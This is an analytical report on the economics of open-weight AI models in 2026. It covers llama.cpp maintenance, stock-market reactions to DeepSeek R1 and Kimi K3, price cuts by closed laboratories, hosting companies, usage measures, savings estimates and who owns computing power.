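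Individuals wrote about 65% of the changes in the earliest quarters but only about 30% by 2026. Companies that release models wrote only 6.7% of the changes that make models work with llama.cpp, and the median company wrote none for its own models. Gerganov's team and volunteers do most of this work. The study's abstract lists model owners among those who bear the burden, which is inconsistent with its own figures.

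Hugging Face added the script that converts models from its site into llama.cpp's file format, and a feature that downloads models from the site directly. Nvidia wrote about half of the 2026 changes to llama.cpp's Vulkan code, which is meant to work on any maker's graphics chips. One of Nvidia's earlier changes to that code added a feature that only its own chips can use.

This is good evidence that local inference depends on a few companies. If Hugging Face stopped paying Gerganov's team, someone else would have to fund the maintenance or do it for free. It is weaker evidence of "capture" if that means the power to raise prices or exclude competitors. Lee and colleagues describe no case of Hugging Face charging for llama.cpp, blocking another distribution site or rejecting a change for commercial reasons. The MIT licence also lets anyone copy the program and develop it separately, and a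 user who already has the model file can run it without Hugging Face.

The findings on chips partly contradict the argument. Nvidia's engineers wrote only a minority of the changes to the code for Nvidia's own chips. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads got their chips to work with that code by adding thin layers that translate its commands. Neither has much of the data-centre market, but both could build on work done for Nvidia's chips. The study does not measure whether Nvidia's changes to Vulkan put other makers' chips at a disadvantage. Individuals' share of the changes could have fallen simply because companies began to contribute more.

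The edge is also narrower than the study's title suggests, because the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, are far too large for a home computer.

Lee and colleagues want the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate dependence on particular file formats and distributors. They also propose requiring anyone who releases a model above a certain size to supply conversion scripts and tested software for at least one system other than Nvidia's. Depending on the threshold, that rule could burden Ai2 and the Apertus team as well as Alibaba. Their third proposal, public money for maintaining tools such as llama.cpp, fits the evidence better, because ggml.ai joined Hugging Face after failing to find lasting funding of its own.

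## What strong open weights do to prices and profits

A strong model that anyone can download limits what other companies can charge for theirs. The loss falls unevenly because laboratories, hosts, clouds and chip makers earn money in different ways. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares two Chinese releases that came close to the best closed models of their day, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Taboga, of the Bank of Italy, argues that open weights redistribute rents (profits above what a firm would earn under full competition) among firms without eliminating those profits.

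### A cheap model and an expensive one

R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, and K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. Both differed from their rivals far more in price than in performance. The table gives Taboga's price figures in dollars per million tokens and, for the 2026 models, the cost of running the whole index.

| Compared in | Model | Weights | Input | Output | Cost of running the index |
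|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Open | 0.55 | 2.19 | |
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | Closed | 2.50 | 10.00 | |
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 3.00 | 15.00 | |
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1-preview | Closed | 15.00 | 60.00 | |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Open | 3.00 | 15.00 | $2,437 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 5.00 | 30.00 | $3,443 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 5.00 | 25.00 | $3,753 |
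| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 10.00 | 50.00 | $5,631 |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Closed | 2.00 | 6.00 | $640 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Open | 1.40 | 4.40 | $712 |

A token from o1-preview cost about 27 times as much as one from R1. The gap was smaller for Moonshot's K3, whose output tokens cost half as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 generated about 130 million tokens on the index's tests, against a median of 63 million for other models, so the full run cost only 29% less than with Sol. K3 was also the slowest of the six 2026 models, at 33 tokens a second compared with 69 for Sol.

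Taboga goes too far in concluding that K3 offered no clear economic advantage over its frontier competitors. The same tests cost more than twice as much on Fable 5, and many companies would accept a slower model for that saving. But K3 was not a second R1, because Grok 4.5, a closed model that scored somewhat lower, ran the tests for about a quarter of K3's cost.

### What happened to share prices

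R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but shares moved mainly a week later, after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. Taboga therefore measures the change in share prices over one trading day, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. For K3, which went on sale on 16 July 2026, the window is two trading days, from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July.

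| | R1 window | K3 window |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World semiconductor index | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Futures linked to OpenAI | Not available | −5.0% |
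| Futures linked to Anthropic | Not available | −1.8% |

Taboga reads the first episode as news about the cost of making AI. DeepSeek reported spending far less on training than its rivals were thought to spend. If others could do the same, they would need fewer chips than investors had assumed, so Nvidia and its suppliers lost value. Moonshot made no such claim about K3. On Taboga's reading, investors learned that there was one more credible supplier at the existing price, which was worst for companies selling similar models. One was Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived. Alibaba and Tencent also train models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares barely moved.

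The evidence on chips is the more convincing of the two. Nvidia trailed the Nasdaq 100 by 14 percentage points in the first window and by only 1.5 points in the second. But investors still worried about chips. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reported fears that cheaper, better models would leave the industry with too much infrastructure.

The other half is harder to judge. Z.ai and MiniMax only listed in January 2026, so nobody knows whether their shares would have fallen just as far after R1. Some of the American results also fit the argument poorly. Alphabet and Meta have plenty of other businesses, yet their shares fell further than Nvidia's in July. The futures linked to Anthropic, which sells little besides its models, fell less than all three, although they trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may not be a reliable guide.

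Taboga does not present any of these returns as effects of the releases. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and in July investors were also reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and reassessing semiconductor shares as a whole. The returns are not adjusted for this other news, which could have hidden part of a release's effect or exaggerated it, so the declines can't be treated as upper limits either. Part of Z.ai's loss may also have come too early to be a reaction to K3. *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*, in The Straits Times, reports that Z.ai's shares fell 28% on the day investors reacted to K3, which implies that they had already lost about 10% the day before.

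The window also ended before Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so investors were reacting to a strong new competitor and a promise to release the weights. A closed K3 might have hurt Z.ai just as much.

### What customers buy besides the weights

Taboga argues that the pattern arises because customers buy a working service, and weights are only one part of it. The table's descriptions follow his list, and the last column shows who could supply each part to a customer who prefers an open model.

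| Part of the service | What it does | Possible suppliers for open models |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts the model repeatedly, manages long tasks and handles errors, as Claude Code does for programming | Makers of coding tools, hosts |
| Tools | Give the model a browser, databases and somewhere to run code | Software companies, clouds |
| Search and retrieval | Find information that is newer than the model or private to the customer | Search companies, the customer |
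| Serving capacity | Delivers answers fast enough and without interruption | Clouds, hosts |
| Guarantees | Cover uptime, security, data handling and legal liability | Clouds, some hosts |

Publishing weights transfers none of this, as Moonshot found when it ran short of serving capacity. Closed laboratories also benefit from switching costs. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that benchmark leads fade within 6 to 12 months but switching costs last, because companies have built Claude Code into their software pipelines and compliance procedures.

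Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although K3 may score higher on their combined benchmarks. They give Anthropic's products as one reason. The other is that benchmarks measure real work imperfectly, so Fable may simply be the better model. If it is, the products explain less of the preference than they seem to. Spending on the developer platform Vercel also favors Anthropic, which took nearly two-thirds of it in August, although open models handled over half of the tokens, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

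The bundle protects the profits of any company that supplies the parts open weights lack, not only closed laboratories. A bank that wants a supplier it can hold legally responsible can contract with Amazon to run an open model. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) page advertises a product that runs open models inside the harness a customer already uses, which removes one reason to stay with a closed model. Harnesses may also matter less in future. *Meta Sparks A Price War* observes that developers now train models to delegate work and manage long tasks, which separate software used to handle. As models do more of this work themselves, developers who release the weights give away more of what a harness used to provide.

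Young hosting companies find it harder to guarantee security. Together AI had to notify customers of a leak of some prompts they had sent in June and July. At its competitor Fireworks, an intruder used internal credentials to reach settings inside a limited number of customers' evaluation jobs (Nexithon Technologies, *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July*, 2026). A large cloud company can charge more for the same weights if customers trust it more.

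### How far closed laboratories have cut prices

Closed laboratories made several large price cuts after K3, a period on which Taboga's study offers little evidence. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% and that of the mid-tier Terra by 20%, but did not change the price of its flagship, Sol (The Indian Express' *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models*). OpenAI attributed the cuts to efficiency gains. But Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, pointed out that at its old price Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. This is unusually direct evidence that an open model limited the price of a closed one.

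In August, Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI then cut Sol's output price from $30 to $20 for three months, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. The South Korean news agency Newspim, citing the Financial Times, reported that an index of American laboratories' token prices had fallen by almost 25% between mid-July and 14 August. In September, Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20%.

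Open weights were not the only cause of falling prices. Before K3 existed, Semafor's *AI price war begins* described customers looking for cheaper models. Meta, which had closed its models by then, launched Muse Spark 1.1 at $4.25 per million output tokens, when Opus 4.8 cost $25. A company with advertising income can undercut laboratories that depend on access fees, whether or not it publishes weights.

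The cuts have been deepest for small models. UBS expects competition to continue pushing down prices for simple, high-volume work while the most capable models keep more of their pricing power, according to etnet's *AI大模型概念股｜傳OpenAI估值升至1.4萬億美元，智譜MiniMax曾彈逾半成可否追入？*. Prices have also fallen at the top of the market, where Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5 in July. But Moonshot set K3's output price at more than 3.5 times its predecessor's, Huxiu notes.

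Price cuts explain little of the recent slowdown in Anthropic's growth. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, and that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Revenue grew by 47%, down from 144% in the previous quarter. Without those reductions, and with the same usage, it would have grown by about 52%. The $600 million doesn't include sales to customers who left for open models or never came, which the company's filing does not report separately. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin also fell, from 19% to 15%, but the company mostly blames expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

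When OpenAI charges a fifth of what it used to for Luna, customers keep part of the money it gives up, and that part does not become another AI company's profit. Taboga's claim that rents have only moved is a hypothesis, because Taboga does not measure total profits in the industry.

### The precedent of open-source software

Taboga bases the hypothesis partly on the 1990s, when open-source programs became commercially important and software vendors feared that free substitutes would end their profits. Both free and proprietary software turned out to support profitable businesses. Many customers wanted a finished product with support and had no use for source code. Vendors moved into services such as managed databases and security. Free web servers helped build the commercial internet, which increased demand for proprietary software too.

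Some vendors also made money from free software. Microsoft went from fighting Linux to selling it on its own cloud, and Amazon built cloud services on open-source databases it did not own. Companies that now release small open models while selling cloud services or larger closed models are doing something similar.

The comparison has limits, two of which Taboga acknowledges. Companies produce open weights through expensive training runs and release them for strategic reasons, whereas volunteers wrote much of the early free software. And the firms whose main product became free lost money, even if the industry as a whole did well. Taboga's examples of successful adaptation, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, are all companies that survived. Sun Microsystems sold expensive servers while cheap machines running Linux spread, and Oracle acquired it in 2010.

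Models also age much faster than operating systems. Each Linux release builds on earlier work, but a model's developer has to pay for a large new training run every few months to stay competitive. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If investors stopped funding new open models, the existing ones would still be free but would soon put little pressure on frontier prices.

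Closed laboratories are also less able to shrink than software vendors were, because they have higher fixed costs. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, according to Nolan. A laboratory with commitments on that scale needs its revenue to keep growing.

### Where the money has gone

Hosts have attracted a great deal of money since the summer.

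| Host | Valuation | Reported business |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | $17.5 billion in July; reportedly seeking $30–40 billion in October | Over $1 billion in annualised revenue |
| Together AI | $8.3 billion in July | Over $1.15 billion in annual bookings |
| Baseten | Up to $30 billion in December | Annualised revenue tripled since June; amount not published |

Together AI's figure, from Verdict's *Open-source AI firm Together AI secures $800m in Series C*, counts signed customer contracts rather than revenue. Baseten's chief executive attributes part of its growth to companies using open weights to build their own alternatives to closed models (PYMNTS's *AI Inference Startup Baseten Raises $3 Billion* (2026)).

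Fireworks has published the most detail. SVDaily's *Fireworks Explodes With $1.5 Billion Round* (2026) reports that the company's revenue grew fivefold in a year while its daily volume rose from 15 trillion tokens to more than 40 trillion. Cloutier and colleagues say this is twice the volume of OpenAI's API in March. If all of its revenue comes from running models, Fireworks earns only about 7 cents per million tokens. But the same figures imply its revenue per token nearly doubled during the year.

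Hosts that sell identical weights should see their prices fall towards cost. The most likely reason for the increase despite this is that 95% of the tokens come from models that customers have adapted to their own data and tasks. To switch to a competing host, a customer has to move its adapted model there, and Fireworks also sells the training.

Higher revenue has not yet brought large profits. People familiar with the accounts of the hosts Fireworks, Baseten and Modal describe their gross margins as slim because chips are expensive to buy or rent, according to Under30CEO's *Fal AI at $16B* (2026). Much of what customers pay hosts therefore goes to the companies that supply the chips. Nvidia is also entering the hosting market, according to Inc. Russia.

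Nvidia has gained the most clearly, despite the losses of January 2025. Its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use increases total consumption of it. R1 did not cause demand for chips to collapse, but it may not have increased demand either, since closed laboratories were also buying huge numbers of chips. Nvidia has also invested in Fireworks (Reuters, *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding*, 2026), Together AI and Baseten.

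Large clouds earn money from both closed and open-weight models. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, according to etnet. Amazon's Bedrock service also sells the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Amazon shares GLM-5.3 revenue with Z.ai based on usage, according to a headline on the page for Yicai's *智谱跌超3%* (2026). The arrangement gives Z.ai foreign customers without the cost of a sales network abroad.

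Closed laboratories have kept growing, though investors disagree about how long that will last. In the autumn, OpenAI was discussing a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, roughly double its February valuation. Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October. The company warns in its prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow.

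Rival open laboratories have done worst on the stock market, as one would expect from Taboga's reading of the K3 episode. By late October, Z.ai and MiniMax had lost $150 billion in combined value from their peaks, and MiniMax was trading below its listing price (Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*). On 1 December, Z.ai closed at HK$379, 87% below its high of HK$2,980, according to *Z.AI Aktie* (2026). Investors have been much more favorable to Moonshot, which also publishes its weights, so openness alone cannot explain the losses. The portfolio manager Leonid Mironov told Bloomberg that Z.ai and MiniMax face competition from both better American models and DeepSeek's more efficient ones.

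Z.ai's share price has fallen even though its API sales grew rapidly in the first half of the year and it raised about $5 billion from new shares and convertible bonds in September. Some of the fall may have little to do with its models, because investors expect DeepSeek and Moonshot to list and compete for the same money, and early investors will be free to sell about 178 million Z.ai shares in January.

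## Who uses open-weight models and what they save

In the latest weekly figures available by 3 December 2026, Chinese models handled 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to competing hosts, and American models handled 19%. Over the previous two weeks, the split was 75% to 17%. American models lead in app stores, with 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Both sets of figures come from CNBC, as cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, and both can be right because they cover different users. OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers who pick a model for each job, while people who install an app usually take whatever model comes with it.

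No single measure covers all use of open-weight models.

| Measure | Recent reading | Whose use it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter tokens | Chinese models 73–75%, American 17–19% | Anyone who buys directly from a developer or cloud, runs a private copy or uses a chatbot |
| OpenRouter spending | Up 7.6-fold from January to November 2026 | The same people, and users of free models |
| Hugging Face downloads | Qwen 2.05 billion, Google 418 million, Meta 227 million in 2026 | Customers of hosts; people who download from other sites |
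| Hugging Face derivatives | Qwen 151,448, Google 82,506 | Companies that keep their adapted models private |
| Visits to AI websites | American models 93% in August 2025 | API customers, app users, anyone running a private copy |
| App downloads | American models 81% in the third quarter of 2026 | API and website users, anyone running a private copy |

Several of these figures sort models by country rather than by openness. A visitor to DeepSeek's website counts as a user of a Chinese model but depends on DeepSeek's servers, much as a ChatGPT user depends on OpenAI's. A programmer who uses the coding tool Cursor counts as an American company's customer, even when Cursor's model is adapted from Moonshot's.

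### OpenRouter against websites and apps

The figures differ partly because they are from different dates. The Lowy Institute's figure for American models, more than 90% of web traffic, is from August 2025. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* gives 93% of nearly 8.2 billion visits for the same month. On OpenRouter, Chinese models had 20% of tokens at the end of June 2025. 一色's *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％* reports that a year later they had 48%, and the American share had fallen from 74% to 32%.

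In July 2026 American companies sent 58% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models, but the Kimi app had only about 86,000 American downloads in the week after K3's launch, according to estimates from the data company Sensor Tower quoted in Fortune (2026). That was nearly five times the previous week's number.

Token counts also give the most weight to users who run the longest jobs. An agent that works through a code base for an hour can use more tokens than many people's chats combined. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, 65 trillion of them through a single model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The article compares only the nine busiest models, of which six Chinese ones handled 111 trillion tokens and three American ones 19 trillion. The Chinese models handled 85% of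 that combined total, but the comparison omits nearly two-fifths of OpenRouter's traffic.

OpenRouter also handled only a small share of paid inference in 2025, just under 1% by one estimate. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using its data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it, because its users are atypical and its data overrepresent models that have no API elsewhere.

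### What a download counts

Hugging Face records a download whenever software requests a model's files, so download counts don't show how many people use a model. An automated test that fetches a model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a cloud company that copies the weights once and serves a million customers adds one.

Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report. One small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, mostly for search software, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, three-quarters as many as the whole Qwen family. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded.

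*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) removes much of this noise by tracking about 1,500 mainstream language models. Between late 2023 and March 2026, people downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. China took the lead only in the summer of 2025. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, mostly because of its small models.

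Among large models, the American ones do better on downloads. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size and age, while DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer than expected. Yet DeepSeek's models accounted for 31% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026, the largest share of any developer. The likely explanation is that most people use very large models through a host, which has to download the weights only once.

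Alibaba claims more downloads for Qwen than Hugging Face counts. The company told reporters that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Fortune (2026) reports that total as covering six months, while CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports it as cumulative. The figure includes downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, so it isn't comparable with Hugging Face's totals for Google and Meta. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about five times as many downloads as Google in 2026.

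Derivatives, the modified versions of a model that people publish, are better evidence that someone worked with it. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times Meta's total, with around 200 more appearing each day. Alibaba puts the number above 300,000. Neither figure includes models that companies adapt for themselves and never publish, such as those many Fireworks customers run.

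### How downloads are spread across developers and countries

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records, and four of the nine researchers work there. They studied 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators, from June 2020 to August 2025. To limit automated traffic, they counted one download per user per day, and only during a model's first year. The table shows what percentage of downloads went to each uploader's models.

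| Uploader | Whole period | Models created in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with no known affiliation | 38.7 | 33.8 |
| International or online groups | 11.3 | 23.8 |
| China | 6.3 | 17.1 |
| United States | 27.5 | 15.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Image generators then brought in thousands of hobbyists, and intermediaries who compress or adapt other people's models emerged later. Hugging Face (2026) reports that industry's share fell from around 70% to 37% by 2025. Among recent models, a community account for LM Studio, a program for running models at home, had the largest share of downloads of any uploader at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen.

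Much of the gap between China's 17% here and the 56% that Lambert and Brand's totals imply comes from how the two sources count downloads. When the LM Studio account compresses a DeepSeek model and someone downloads the result, the download is listed in the table under an online group. Lambert and Brand count only mainstream language models and assign each to its developer's home country. Their method is better for measuring whose models people rely on, while the table is better for measuring who distributes them.

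Longpre and colleagues also found that users have become less able to inspect what they download. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### Tokens up 44-fold, spending up 7.6-fold

OpenRouter reported on 26 November that its customers bought 44 times as many tokens in the week of 16 November as in the week of 5 January, and spent 7.6 times as much. The average price is spending divided by tokens, so it changed by a factor of

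7.6 / 44 ≈ 0.17

which is a fall of 83%. A customer whose use followed the average, and who paid $1,000 for a billion tokens in January, would have paid $7,600 for 44 billion in November. The price per million tokens would have dropped from $1 to about 17 cents.

YipitData, which sells market data, gives three causes for falling average prices: direct price cuts, discounts for text that a model has already processed, and a move to cheaper models. The 83% fall therefore doesn't mean that any particular model became 83% cheaper. Suppose, hypothetically, that closed models cost $6 per million tokens, open models cost $1, and closed models start with 80% of the tokens. The average price is $5. If the shares swap, it falls to $2, a 60% drop with no price cuts. Even if everyone left closed models, it would fall only to $1, an 80% drop. So unless the actual price gap was much wider than sixfold,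 something besides switching contributed to the 83% fall.

OpenRouter's totals exclude free models and do not separate open-weight models from closed ones. They also don't measure savings. November's tokens would have cost nearly six times as much at January's prices, but customers would not have bought most of them at those prices.

### The $25 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tried to measure how much customers lose by not using open models. They matched OpenRouter's daily token counts and prices from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores. Open models cost 16% as much as closed ones on average and scored 90% as well on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. They handled about 20% of tokens but, because of their lower prices, earned only 4% of the revenue.

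Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that were "dominated", meaning that an open model cost less and scored better. In a simulation, they moved the users of each dominated model to an open alternative. This cut total spending on OpenRouter by between 57% and 80%, depending on how they chose the replacement. They applied the middle of that range, about 70%, to an outside estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025 and got savings of $24.8 billion a year. With other estimates of the market's size, the savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

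A saving of 70% is possible only if at least 70% of spending went to models that the study counts as dominated. So many customers are unlikely to be making the same mistake, and Nagle and Yue do not claim that they are. They treat the $24.8 billion as the value that customers place on factors other than price and benchmark scores, such as trust in a brand, the trouble of switching or reluctance to use foreign models. Their data cannot separate these reasons or show how much of the figure reflects closed models being better at real work than their scores suggest.

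The comparison also uses the price per token rather than the price customers pay for a finished job. An open model saves them less if it needs more tokens for the same job, as Taboga found with Kimi K3.

Nagle and Yue argue that their estimate is conservative, since people who sign up to a marketplace of models are probably more willing than most to try open ones. This is persuasive about how often people choose open models but less so about the savings, because a large company that buys directly from OpenAI may be paying for guarantees that OpenRouter's users do without. Nagle also holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software and published his summary, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025).

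### What has changed since 2025

The 80% closed share is out of date, at least on OpenRouter. In the week to 22 November 2026, two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3-Flash, handled 37% of tokens there, compared with 21% for all open models in the 2025 study. Evidently, some of the switching to open models that Nagle and Yue found was not happening has since happened.

But American models have kept their customers. The three in OpenRouter's top nine handled 19 trillion tokens that week, nearly three times the platform's entire traffic a year earlier. Much of the growth in the use of open models is therefore new work, which people might never have paid a closed model to do. Harpreet Arora of the developer platform Vercel, quoted by 一色, said customers had begun using the cheapest model that is good enough for tasks that don't need the best one.

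YipitData describes OpenRouter's users as unusually quick to chase low prices, so customers elsewhere may be moving more slowly. This also makes their 83% figure a poor guide to what a typical company pays.

### When switching is worth the trouble

Switching to a different model through OpenRouter requires only a small code change, but testing whether the new model does the job takes longer because prompts that work with one model can fail with another.

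Suppose that testing an open model costs a company $20,000 in staff time. The open model's tokens cost a sixth as much as the closed model's, but it uses twice as many, so switching cuts the bill by two-thirds. A company spending $50,000 a month on the closed model would recover the testing cost in under three weeks. One spending $500 a month would need five years, and the open model would be obsolete long before then. Some of the apparent waste in Nagle and Yue's figures may come from small customers who calculated, or guessed, that switching would save them too little to justify the testing.

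The same inertia can later keep an open model in use. Lambert observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that many companies set one up, find it good enough and never replace it.

### Four users and what they needed

Lindy, a start-up that sells an AI assistant, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, says the switch saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones, so a company with a large bill could plausibly save that much.

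Cursor built its own model, Composer 2, on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. It didn't name the base model when it announced Composer 2 in March 2026, but within a day a developer found Kimi K2.5's name in its API traffic, and Cursor admitted that it should have disclosed the base. It used the same base for Composer 2.5 in May and reportedly put 85% of that model's compute into further training. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.7. Free weights spared Cursor the cost of training from scratch, but it still needed specialists and a large amount of compute.

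Relevance AI, a Sydney start-up, builds agents for companies including Canva and KPMG. Open-weight models handled 5% to 7.5% of its traffic at the start of 2026 and 20% to 25% by August, according to Xinhua's *中国人工智能模型在澳受关注* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in publicizing Chinese models, but it acknowledges that companies running their own copy of a model still pay for chips, servers and upkeep. Renting eight chips at $3 an hour each costs about $17,500 a month, whether or not they are in use. Companies with light or irregular use will usually spend less with a hosting provider.

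A public body such as the canton of Ticino, which chose Apertus for translation, may care more about privacy than price. A government that runs the model on a machine it controls can translate personal files without sending them to an AI company.

Most of the evidence on poorer countries comes from website traffic. RAND found that after DeepSeek R1 came out, Chinese models' share of visits passed 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11, with the largest gains in developing countries and those close to China. Those visitors were using free chatbots and needed no hardware of their own. As Conversable Economist (2026) notes, web traffic misses any organisation that downloads a model and runs it. Lambert expects businesses outside the richest countries to rely heavily on open weights, because ChatGPT doesn't suit many of their needs, but he says outsiders can see very little of this use. Which models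 these businesses can run probably depends on their hardware. A compressed four-billion-parameter Qwen3 takes up about 2 gigabytes and works on an ordinary laptop, while Kimi K3 needs a rack of expensive chips.

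## Who owns the computing power

Training a model near the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips at once, and even running a large open-weight model takes several. Five American companies own most of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held over 70% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI, a research group that draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, puts the five companies' share in early 2024 at 63%.

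### Owners and renters

To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it overstates the usefulness of chips that have a high peak speed but are awkward to use.

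The company estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the Chinese total from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The rows overlap because the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent are also counted under their owners.

| Company | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | How it gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | Owns them; rents many to cloud customers |
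| Meta | About 2.3 million | Owns them, and has begun renting more |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Mostly uses its own data centres |
| All Chinese companies | About 2.8 million | Buy, make, smuggle and rent abroad |

OpenAI and Anthropic compete at the frontier while owning very little hardware. Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, a direct competitor, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Independent open-weight laboratories also rent. MiniMax does all its research on cloud services, and Z.ai does most of its research on them. A laboratory can therefore do without its own chips if it has enough money and a chip owner is willing to rent to it.

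Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power run from about 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's lowest figure, about 5%, covers chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made at home. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also reports an estimate based on customs records, which counts chips by location. By that estimate, 72% of the computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. ChinaTalk's total works out at 14% because it adds smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

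### What the largest owners spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

Not all of this money buys AI hardware, but independent laboratories mostly raise far smaller sums. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The $3 billion that Moonshot hopes to raise from its stock listing would cover about 8% of that. The same page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, which includes serving customers as well as research.

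In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at the five largest owners of computing power would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to sustain that spending.

### What a training run costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run with this formula:

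cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

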